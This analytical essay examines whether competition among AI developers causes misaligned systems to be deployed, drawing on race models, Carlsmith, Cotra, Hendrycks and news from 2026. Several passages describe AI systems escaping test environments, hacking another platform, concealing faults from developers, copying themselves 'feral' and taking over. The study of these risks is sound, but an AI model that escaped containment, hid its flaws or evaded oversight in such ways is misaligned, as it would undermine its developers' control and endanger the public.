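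The externality also survives, since the loss of 1,000 in the calculation includes only the developer's own loss. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), an economics paper, models a related problem in which firms delegate computing capacity to an AI agent that may divert some of it to an unauthorised task. If the diversion also harms other firms, the investors who pay for the capacity may ignore part of the harm. The danger can be self-reinforcing, because the prospect of a loss shared by all firms lowers the reward that an agent expects from useful work, which helps to sustain the diversion. The problem requires other firms that can be harmed, but not a race to be first, so it would remain if rivalry were removed. A single owner of every firm, however, would bear all of the harm.

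A system can also get out before anyone decides to release it, which Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment. A hurried developer might build a weaker test environment, but even a patient one has to run a powerful system somewhere to test it.

Even a developer without competitors would have some reason to deploy a risky system, because the system could be useful. For example, people would die of cancer during each month of delay, some of whom the system might have saved. A developer who wanted to save lives might accept a risk that a more selfish one would refuse.

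Other steps in the argument become much weaker without competition. Developers no longer take risks because their rivals do, and they can no longer reason that a disaster will happen whether or not they hold back. It is also harder to explain why a developer would deploy a system it knew to be misaligned, because it could repair the system first and lose only time. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that one day almost every responsible developer will know that existing systems are prone to seek power, and that people will use them anyway. That scenario depends heavily on the existence of other, less responsible developers.

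A truce would remove competition without changing the number of developers, while a merger would reduce it. In the example above, ten developers with no interest in beating one another would still have a 40% chance of producing at least one dangerous deployment, compared with 5% for a single developer. Merging them into one would therefore reduce this particular danger more than a truce would, although it would make the outcome depend on the judgement of a single organisation.

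Competition is therefore unnecessary for the conclusion that someone might deploy a misaligned system. It matters mainly for the stronger claim that developers will deploy one even after recognising the danger, because it explains why they would not simply wait. Carlsmith does not divide his 5% or 10% between these routes to deployment, so we cannot infer from his estimate how much safer a world without competition would be.

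### Assumed or argued for?

In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra (2022) uses the premise differently, as one of three assumptions that she argues would together make an AI takeover more likely than not. The first, which she calls "racing forward", is that companies will aggressively train the most powerful models they can, without pausing before the models could defeat humanity. The second is that companies will work hard on everyday safety but take only basic precautions against a takeover. The third is that training in which people reward a model for doing well on many kinds of task will keep producing more capable models.

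Cotra says she adopts the first two assumptions as a starting point for discussion, not because she believes them. Her story has one company, Magma, and no competitors. "Racing forward" describes what Magma does but not why. Cotra does argue briefly from competition that someone, "perhaps an authoritarian government", will probably try to build such systems and that everyone will feel some pressure to get there first. She also thinks that, with a lot of preparation, people might coordinate to be more careful.

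Cotra takes the scenario seriously more because of what developers believe than because of rivalry. Training that stops a model from insulting customers or deleting their files may be enough to make it sell, and many researchers and executives did not seem to think a takeover was likely. A company that shared their view would deploy a dangerous system in good faith. A later essay on Cold Takes, the website that published her piece, gives rivalry a larger part in the failure, which it attributes to the difficulty of measuring whether an AI system is safe, combined with strong incentives to train and deploy systems as fast as possible.

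Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on the premise than Carlsmith or Cotra do. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that their book's main argument is technical and conditional, leaving open whether anyone will build a superhuman AI. They claim that present training methods cannot reliably give an AI system the goals its developers want, so building a superhuman one would lead to disaster by default. The objection about planes is also weaker against them because it assumes that people survive the first few crashes and learn from them.

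In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss why companies go ahead. A researcher at OpenAI might reason that the company would carry on without them, and that Google would carry on without OpenAI, so they may as well take the salary. Yudkowsky and Soares see some truth in this, and quote Elon Musk, who said in 2025 that he had held back from AI until he realised that it was "happening whether I do it or not". But they do not think such reasoning is the biggest factor at most companies.

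They give more weight to optimism and to a culture that has grown used to extreme risk. Bridge engineers, they write, generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while some AI leaders speak calmly of a 10% or 25% chance of catastrophe. They also suspect that the industry selected for this attitude, since people who took the danger seriously did not start AI companies. They observe that engineers who now say China would otherwise get there first did not give that reason when OpenAI began.

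Much of this is conjecture about other people's motives, and Yudkowsky and Soares label parts of it as guesses. Still, they have known many of the people involved, and notably, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI do not consider competition the main explanation. If they are right, much of the recklessness would remain even if the race ended.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, gave a similarly mixed explanation of the race in testimony to Canada's parliament, published by openparliament.ca. He listed the belief that "somebody else will" do it, the desire for money and, for some people, the wish to create a new species. In his view, the companies would like someone to defuse the race but wrongly think this is impossible. He argued that policy could slow it by restricting access to computer chips and energy.

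The strongest version of the premise is that companies will release systems they know to be dangerous. One expert who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* expected market forces to push firms into releasing models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable". But in another comment in the same survey, a participant suggested that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident because of the backlash that would follow. These are individual opinions, and evidence for either has to come from what companies do.

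### Release decisions in 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two firms no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

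Both companies were holding back their strongest models. If competition always forced developers to release, one of them would have done so for fear that the other was about to. This is good evidence against the crudest form of the premise, but weak evidence about how long they will wait. Companies normally have unreleased models they are still testing, and each loses less by waiting while the other waits too. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

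A model withheld from the public can still be deployed, since internal use counts as deployment if it gives the model real-world influence. Unreleased models already have some. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. A model that helps design its successor has a more worrying kind of influence, because its flaws could affect the next system.

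According to Mills, people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from some dangers, such as criminals using the models. It would do less to reduce competition, since a company can get ahead of its rivals by using its best model for its own research. The mechanisms that may have raised minimum standards for medicines act mostly on products that companies sell. Customers could not reject a model they never saw, and courts and regulators would find it harder to learn of a problem. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

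Models have also been deployed unintentionally, on a small scale. Mills attributes the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to unreleased models. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, describes models breaking out of their test environments and blames such problems on the race to train and release better ones. Haste may well have contributed, but nobody chose to release these models, so the incidents are the clearest support for the part of Carlsmith's argument that holds without competition.

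A stronger test of competitive pressure came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model from November to January. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and could last longer if progress was too slow. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

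News reports differed on what Anthropic had paused. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a halt to the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) described a delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and added that models already on sale were not affected. *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS, 2026) said that training and some product launches had both been delayed. The difference matters because a company can still use a model whose release it has paused, but it can't use one it hasn't trained yet.

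Anthropic therefore slowed down voluntarily while it had close rivals, which a developer under overwhelming competitive pressure would not do. How much it gave up is less clear. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". Investors did not seem alarmed, and Nolan reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. If investors had expected Anthropic to lose its position because of the delay, the price should have fallen. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

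Amodei also proposed an internal deployment rule under which developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own. The company may want to test the procedure before extending it. But the shorter wait is also what one would expect from a developer that feels real but limited competitive pressure and would accept a longer delay under a common rule than it will impose on itself.

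## The assumption that safety costs performance

Even a developer in a hurry has no reason to skip a precaution that has no downside. An argument that rivalry makes developers less careful therefore depends on a safety-performance tradeoff, in which more safety means less speed or capability. In the 2013 race model, a developer gives up one unit of capability for each unit of safety.

To see how much depends on that choice, let a unit of safety cost *k* units of capability, so that the developer with the highest *c* − *ks* wins. If nobody knows anyone's capability, giving up a little safety *ε* now gains *kε* in the race, and the equilibrium level of safety becomes

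*s* = *µ*/(*ken*).

With two developers, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, safety is 0.5 when *k* is 1 and complete when *k* is 0.5 or less. At *k* = 0, every developer chooses complete safety, regardless of the number of rivals or the enmity between them. If *k* is negative, safety helps a developer win, so competition encourages it. Competition could still speed up research, but it would not produce a race to the bottom on safety.

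### Competitive pressure as a slope

A developer's temptation to cut corners also depends on how much a small gain in performance improves its chance of winning. Allan Dafoe, a researcher in AI governance, argued in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute that a high-stakes race makes everyone in it more willing to cut corners. In a later exchange with a reader, he described competitive pressure as the slope of the curve that plots a developer's chance of winning against its investment in winning.

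Extra effort does not improve a developer's chance of winning if the contest is a lottery, or if the developer is too far ahead or behind for effort to matter. When rivals are close, extra effort can improve that chance a lot. Dafoe expects that as competitive pressure rises, some competitors will drop out and the rest will put more into winning and less into everything else.

The contest that Emery-Xu and colleagues used to add luck to the 2013 model allows a calculation of the slope. If a developer's chance of winning is *q* and the decisiveness of the race is *m*, the slope is *mq*(1 − *q*), which gives these values:

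| Decisiveness | Rivals level | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0 (pure luck) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *m* = 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| *m* = 6 | 1.50 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

At *m* = 6, an extra 0.01 of performance raises either rival's chance of winning by about 1.5 percentage points if the two are level, and by almost nothing if a gap of 1 separates them. So a distant leader exerts little pressure when performance largely decides the race. At *m* = 1, where luck matters more, the same gap leaves both rivals under a good deal of pressure, because the laggard still has a real chance of winning.

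The incentive to make a small cut in safety is the product of three factors: how much performance the cut adds, how much each unit of added performance raises the chance of winning, and how much the prize is worth. If any of the three is zero, there is no incentive.

### Safe for the customer, safe for the world

The reader who prompted Dafoe's explanation had objected that competition often improves safety. Car makers and sellers of baby products advertise how safe their goods are, and many customers pay extra for safety. The reader agreed that competition would probably make AI less safe, but blamed externalities. The reader argued that advanced AI would not be a big problem if it threatened only its developers and their customers.

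Dafoe replied that they were using "safety" differently. He meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, rather than of the customer. A customer will notice if an AI system deletes files, but gets almost no private benefit from a small reduction in the chance that the system will help to disempower humanity, and so has little reason to pay for it. Some precautions serve both purposes, so Dafoe suggested thinking of safety as what remains after accounting for performance.

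This definition answers the objection about cars, but it makes the conflict between safety and performance partly a matter of definition, because it excludes safety work that improves the product. The remaining work could be large or small, and some of it could reduce performance very little. Anyone who uses the definition still has to show that this work reduces performance enough to matter.

Dafoe also disputed that externalities of the kind the reader described are necessary. People may accept a greater risk to themselves to keep up in a more intense contest, much as bidders use up resources in an auction where everyone pays and only one wins. Each competitor still harms the others, but does so by reducing their chances of winning.

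A change to the 2013 model supports him. Suppose a disaster harms only the winner, and a loser gets 1 − *e* whatever happens to the winner's system. When nobody knows anyone's capability, equilibrium safety is then 1 − *e* + *µ*/*n*, capped at 1. With five developers, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 30%, compared with 60% when the disaster harms everyone. With two developers and *e* = 1, it is 50% in both cases. Harm to others can make the race much more dangerous, but developers may neglect safety even when a disaster would harm only the winner.

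### How developers can take back a safety gain

Research that reduces the tradeoff between safety and performance could still fail to make the AI systems in use less risky. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* (2022) describes a scenario in which researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and tell every company, yet a few years later the systems in use are as risky as before. The app implements a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Dafoe.

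In the model, a curve gives the highest performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system if it avoids disaster. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so that a system with the same performance is now safer. But more powerful systems that were too dangerous to attempt may now be worth the risk, so companies pursue them. This is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk when an activity becomes safer. Cyclists who ride faster because they wear helmets usually lose only part of the benefit, but competition between companies can eliminate the safety gain entirely.

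Risk compensation doesn't require competition, however. The essay *Notes on risk compensation* considers a single developer that chooses a level of capability *C* after outsiders have done an amount *S* of safety work. Suppose the chance of avoiding disaster is exp(−*C*/*S*). The developer gets *C* + *b* if it avoids disaster and 0 otherwise, where *b* is how much better life without AI is than a disaster. As capability increases, the reward rises at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *b*) and the chance of avoiding disaster falls at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The developer's expected payoff is highest where these rates are equal, at *C* = *S* − *b*, or at *C* = 0 if *S* is below *b*.

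With *b* = 1, the results are:

| Safety work | Capability chosen | Risk of disaster | Risk if capability cannot exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 53% |
| 8 | 7 | 58% | 31% |
| 16 | 15 | 61% | 17% |

With no limit on capability, more safety work makes disaster more likely. The essay compares the early stage to aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the risk per flight, because passengers had little to gain from more reckless flying. The last column of the table shows a similar rise and fall.

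Modeling Cooperation calls such a limit a performance boundary, a level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Safety research helps most reliably when developers are reckless, because they are already at the boundary and cannot convert the safety gain into performance. More cautious developers can still use the gain to increase performance. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds a similar effect in races between states, where risk compensation weakens or reverses safety improvements if the competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies.

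These results are a warning about safety research, not a case against it. Modeling Cooperation considers an outright increase in risk highly unlikely in practice, because its model produces one only under two restrictive assumptions. In the version of the 2013 model above, lowering *k* from 1 to 0.5 raises safety from 0.5 to 1, and developers don't offset any of that gain by taking more risk. One difference is that the prize in that model doesn't grow with the winner's capability. How much of a safety gain remains therefore depends on how much developers can still benefit from taking more risk. In AI that seems to be a lot, since they keep finding uses for more capable systems.

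### Compute prices and subsidies

Developers use computing power, or compute, both to improve performance and to make systems safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked what happens when its price changes. In their model, a developer that spends *Y* units of compute on performance and *X* on safety achieves

*p* = *BY*ᵝ and *s* = *AX*ᵅ/*p*ᶿ.

Here *p* is performance, and *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, while *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance.

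*θ* measures the size of the tradeoff, or how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful. A high value means a large "safety tax", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's term for what a developer gives up by deploying an aligned system instead of an equivalent unaligned one. *θ* can also be zero or negative, as when customers will only buy driverless cars that are both safe and capable.

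Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical developers, more expensive compute improves safety only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Suppose that *α* and *β* are both one half and that cheap compute lets a developer quadruple its spending on both safety and performance. Performance and *X*ᵅ both double. If *θ* is 2, the doubled performance divides the odds of safety by four, while the doubled *X*ᵅ multiplies them by two. The odds therefore fall from 9 to 4.5, and the chance of avoiding disaster drops from 90% to 82%. If *θ* is one half, the chance rises from 90% to 93%. In this model, making compute scarce to slow everyone down therefore helps only if safety would otherwise fall behind performance.

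They also consider subsidies that lower the price of compute for one developer, which remains free to spend the savings on performance. A large enough subsidy can bring the risk of disaster close to zero, because the other developers can hardly compete and the favoured one can concentrate on safety. This assumes that the favoured developer wants performance only to win. A developer that valued powerful AI for its own sake might keep pursuing performance.

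Smaller subsidies can backfire by encouraging the other developers to cut corners. When the tradeoff is fairly strong, helping the more productive developer is better than helping the laggard, because it widens the gap and relieves pressure on the leader. When the tradeoff is very strong, the safest option in the paper's example is no subsidy at all. If each developer can cause a disaster and *θ* is low, helping the laggard is better.

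Subsidising the more cautious developer isn't reliably safer either. If its rival is only somewhat less cautious, the rival may respond by taking more risks. The cautious developer would have given up less safety to keep pace than the rival does if the rival had received the money instead. Helping the cautious developer is consistently better only if its rival believes safety is very easy to achieve, and only if the winner alone can cause a disaster.

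Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by computing equilibria for many combinations of parameter values, so the claims are observed patterns rather than proven theorems. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and suggests that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. Such discounts would address the tradeoff directly, since a developer would have to be safe to get the cheaper compute that helps it win.

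### What sets the size of the tradeoff

Some conflict between safety and performance may be unavoidable. According to *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety*, for almost any agent that achieves a goal safely, another could achieve more of it unsafely. This is plausible, because ruling out dangerous methods cannot give a system more options. But this argument concerns the best possible systems, and real developers may be able to improve safety and performance together.

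Other industries show evidence of such slack. *Fuzzy Frontiers of Production* studied eleven firms in one narrowly defined industry and found that higher accident rates went with lower production, even after controlling in detail for inputs and for differences between plants. According to the study, the usual assumption that firms produce as much as their inputs allow cannot fully explain this. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since a factory accident can stop work immediately, while neglecting a rare catastrophic risk may have no effect on a developer for years.

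Alignment work improved the product when language models were trained to follow instructions. A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because questions often come in lists. OpenAI's InstructGPT models, published in 2022, learned from human examples and ratings to do what users asked. People who compared answers preferred those from a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so *k* was negative for that kind of alignment. However, *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training on human feedback, by making AI more reliable, may also have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous models.

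Compute for safety research has to be taken from something else. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a developer initially gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and the rest to customers. Under the paper's formulas, doubling the safety share at the expense of capability research would make safety knowledge accumulate 21% faster and lengthen an 18-month development period by less than three weeks. Taking the compute from customers instead would cause no delay but would reduce revenue. These figures are illustrative assumptions, but under them a developer could substantially increase its safety work without losing much speed. That increase may still not be enough, because even if every developer had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, they would still be racing, and the risk in the paper's main scenario would fall only from 75% to 54%. UChicago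 News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that the split may also depend on the number of firms.

Time lost to safety precautions is hard to make up. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* proposes measuring the burden of a precaution by how much it slows a developer's progress. With its example of a 20% slowdown, an 18-month project would take 22.5 months. A developer with a year's lead would still finish first, but one with a three-month lead would not. Safety work delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by six weeks.

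The burden a precaution places on a developer doesn't always predict whether the developer will adopt it. Redwood Research expects it to when the developer understands the risks and is short of time, because such a developer will choose the precautions that reduce risk most for the burden they impose. A company under pressure from regulators, employees or the public may instead choose whatever satisfies them, and could ignore an effective, low-burden measure that nobody has asked for.

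Rules can change the tradeoff without any advance in technology. If a government bans the sale of AI systems that have not passed certain tests, skipping the tests no longer gets a developer to market sooner. In competing for customers, *k* is then close to zero up to the standard the tests require, much as it is for a drug company that must complete clinical trials. The tradeoff remains beyond that standard, so developers may do only what the tests demand. A ban on sales also does not cover systems a developer uses only for its own research.

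## Competition as natural selection, and the "Moloch" argument

In a race model, a developer cuts corners because it expects to gain by doing so. Selection doesn't depend on that expectation, because incautious developers can outgrow cautious ones whatever their motives. People who describe competition as a law of nature usually mean something like this. On this view, persuading one developer to be more careful would achieve little, because a less careful one would take its place.

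### "Moloch"

The best-known statement of this view is *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Moloch is an ancient god to whom worshippers sacrificed children. Alexander takes the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for systems that everybody hates but helps to maintain.

In one of Alexander's examples, a few rats reach an island full of food and have time to make art. They multiply until food is scarce. Some rats then give up art to spend longer looking for food, which makes them less likely to starve than the others. After some generations no rat makes art, and any group that revives it dies out, though no rat ever disliked art. Alexander finds a similar pattern in arms races, sweatshops, the spread of farming and the prisoner's dilemma. Competitors can sacrifice something they value to compete better, and those who do displace the rest.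 Once everyone has made the sacrifice, they have all lost what they valued and no one has an advantage from it.

He also asks why the world is not already much worse, and lists four restraints. When resources are plentiful, competitors can use some for things like art without losing out. Physical limits can make cruelty inefficient, since a slave owner who withholds food and sleep gets less work from his slaves. Companies and politicians have to offer customers, workers and voters some of what they want. People can also coordinate through laws, guilds, customs and other agreements that can be enforced.

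Alexander thinks the preferences of customers and workers are a fragile restraint on competition. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer conditions that Ethiopians will accept. But if the plantation discovers a pesticide that raises yields and makes customers ill without their knowing the cause, competition pushes it to use the pesticide. Similarly, if a misaligned AI system passes its tests, customers will buy it until they learn of the flaw.

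He expects technology to weaken all four restraints, partly because a superintelligent AI would be more powerful than any coalition against it. He hopes that one AI that shares human values will become strong enough to suppress competition altogether. But anyone who believes this has a reason to race, to help the right developer win.

One of Alexander's examples has gone better than he expected. He wrote that no scientific journal had an incentive to start registering studies early and publishing negative results on its own, because its rivals would have more exciting findings. More than 300 journals now offer to accept studies before the results are known. Alexander had classed science among the milder traps, in which competition wastes a lot but does not eliminate those who hold back, so this does not refute his argument about the severe ones, but it does suggest that a trap can look permanent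 shortly before people start to leave it.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and argues that niceness could triumph if they were only 95% selfish. This objection works better against the prisoner's dilemma than against the argument from selection, because rats that share their food still die out if sharing puts them at enough of a disadvantage. A little unselfishness is more likely to help if people use it to punish cheats or support a common rule than if they simply accept losses.

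### From selection to selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the analogy a more exact form. He starts from three conditions for natural selection set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin:

1. Variation: individuals differ from one another.
2. Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

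None of these conditions requires genes, and AI systems plausibly meet all three. Developers and users adapt AI agents to different jobs, so there are many versions. New versions inherit methods and data from old ones, even when a developer trains them from scratch. People also buy, copy and imitate some systems more than others.

Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes a population. Suppose each variant passes on a trait *z* unchanged, and *w* is the factor by which the variant multiplies in a generation. Then

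change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*.

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if variants with more of the trait multiply faster and negative if they multiply more slowly. Suppose half of all AI agents always obey the law (*z* = 1) and the other half break it when they can avoid getting caught (*z* = 0). In each generation, the law-abiding agents increase by 20% and the others by 30%. The covariance is −0.025 and the average growth factor is 1.25, so the law-abiding share falls by two percentage points to 48%. It falls to 31% after ten generations and less than 2% after fifty. Hendrycks stresses that the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and that AI systems could go through generations far faster than animals do.

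These growth rates are invented, and the argument depends on real ones favouring the wrong agents. Hendrycks gives several reasons to expect that they would. An agent willing to break the law has more options than one that isn't. An agent that a company has built into its daily operations is inconvenient to shut down, so it lasts longer. An agent that only appears useful may spread as well as one that is useful. He calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help a system spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends to.

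Evolution has also produced kindness, but Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms behind it would protect people from AI. People return favours, but a very advanced AI might not need any from humans. Animals make sacrifices for their relatives, but AI systems would be more closely related to one another than to humans. Cooperative groups can outcompete others, but people might add nothing to a group of AIs. More intelligent systems might become more moral, but that would help only if moral truths exist, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them.

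His remedies include rewarding the right behaviour in training, giving systems an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions, and inspecting their internal workings. He expects selection to favour systems that slip through gaps in each of these, so he recommends using many together. He also proposes that AI systems with different goals band together, with human help, against any that tries to dominate, and that governments regulate AI much as they regulate aviation. He argues that people should not give AI systems rights for several decades, because rights would limit human influence over which systems spread. Finally, he urges companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to "extinguish competitive pressures", so his argument assumes competition but he thinks people could remove it.

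The weakest part of Hendrycks's argument is the step from selfish traits to catastrophe. Under his definition, an AI that takes over somebody's job has behaved selfishly even if it has no concept of a human, and so did the power loom. Selection can favour many such traits without producing a system that resists its owners, and that resistance is what would make AI so dangerous.

### Domesticated AI

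Boudry and Friederich make a related objection in *The Selfish Machine*. They agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but so, they point out, does dog breeding. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or stopped them from reproducing, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Blind selection tends to produce selfish animals, but when people choose which animals reproduce, the result depends on what those people want. So far, people have decided which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, and GPT-5 did not come from slightly different copies of GPT-4 competing to survive.

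AI development also differs from ordinary evolution in how new designs arise. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, and engineers can redesign a system from scratch, whereas evolution mostly works through small changes within separate lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich think these differences matter less than the fact that intelligent people do the selecting.

Hendrycks anticipates this reply. He argues that people under competitive pressure select whatever keeps them competitive, so that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Boudry and Friederich respond by pointing to other industries. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators set standards. Nuclear power has also become safer, and now causes very few deaths per unit of energy. Hendrycks himself cites a 95% fall in US commercial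 aviation deaths over 20 years as an argument for regulating AI. Both sides therefore agree that competition is compatible with safety, but they disagree about how likely people are to select safe AI systems.

There are good reasons to doubt that domestication would make AI safe. Breeders also get whatever accompanies the trait they select, so those who wanted flat-faced pugs produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a domesticated system need not be safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army might select the most lethal AI. They also concede that AI has more uses than a nuclear reactor, and so more ways to go wrong, and that engineers understand it less well. They reply that early plant breeders knew nothing about DNA either. But those breeders sometimes produced poisonous crops, so the comparison is reassuring only if mistakes with AI would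 be as easy to contain.

A capable AI system might also work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its faults. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already have to be somewhat selfish to want to hide its selfishness. For selection to produce that selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and correcting the trend. This is a strong objection to Hendrycks's account of where selfishness would come from, but a much weaker one to Carlsmith's argument, in which a misaligned system acquires the wrong goal in training and then conceals it. Boudry and Friederich accept that deception could lead to catastrophe even without natural selection.

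Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI systems could "go feral", as domestic animals do when people lose control of their breeding. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power or money, blind selection could take over. They agree with Hendrycks that this would be gravely dangerous.

The models that escaped their test environments in 2026 were not feral in this sense. To start a feral population, a model would have to copy itself onto other computers, keep the copies running and produce variants that inherited its traits. Escaping from a test environment or hacking another company does none of this by itself. But a system is domesticated only if people control its reproduction, and developers can hardly be sure of that control if they cannot control where the system acts. A model that can break into other computers also has one of the skills it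 would need to run copies of itself there.

### Training models to please an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when an audience selects between a model's outputs. They gave two small language models, Qwen and Llama, three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material. For each of 1,024 items per task, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a variant, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both versions.

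They compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items and used another language model to look for dishonest or harmful content. The table shows some results for training that included the audience's thoughts. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original, minus 50 percentage points.

| Job and model | Gain (percentage points) | Problem measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
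| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misleading pitches | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misleading pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Unsupported figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Unsupported figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Unsupported figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Unsupported figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou also measured populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe acts in the social media posts. Across both models, problems became more common in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which contained fewer unsupported figures even as they became more popular. Success and dishonesty often rose together, but Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales.

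Some of the headline numbers make the effect sound larger than it was. A 14% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. The abstract sets it beside a 6.3% increase in sales, but the training method that produced that increase raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The reported 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is more substantial, since the share of Qwen's posts containing it nearly tripled. But "disinformation" here means any figure absent from the source, even if it is true. In one example, a post gave 80 deaths from a bombing when the source article reported at least 78.

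The results also depended on the simulated audience, which included film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced these characters with profiles giving only details such as age, education and income, populist language still rose by 19% on average and misleading pitches by 18%. Unsupported figures in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%. A separate test found that the gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, at least for one model and one job. Participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%.

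The experiment shows that an audience can select for dishonesty without wanting it, even when the models are told to be truthful. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not reward accuracy, much as the coffee drinkers could not avoid a pesticide they didn't know about. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know more and penalise fabrications.

The results are much weaker evidence about firms. In the experiment, no company lost customers over a discovered lie, paid a fine or went bankrupt. Even rivalry played little part, because the competing versions in training came from the same model. A monopoly that wanted to sell more could train its model the same way and get the same result. Suppliers can also refuse to allow such training. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job. It had no comparable restriction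 on the sales or social media tasks.

### Commons that people managed

Hendrycks uses overfishing to illustrate a collective trap. Each fisher gains by catching more, though none wants the fish to disappear. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people use commons, which are shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. She found that many groups had avoided ruining a shared resource without selling it or handing control to the state.

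One case in her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) is the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers had clashed over the best places to fish. In the 1970s they began to develop a system of named fishing spots. Each September they drew lots for a starting spot, and every day each boat moved to the next one along, so everyone got a turn at the good spots. Anyone who cheated had to take a spot that was someone else's that day, and that person had every reason to object. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the common pasture as they could feed through the winter, and neighbours could easily check this too.

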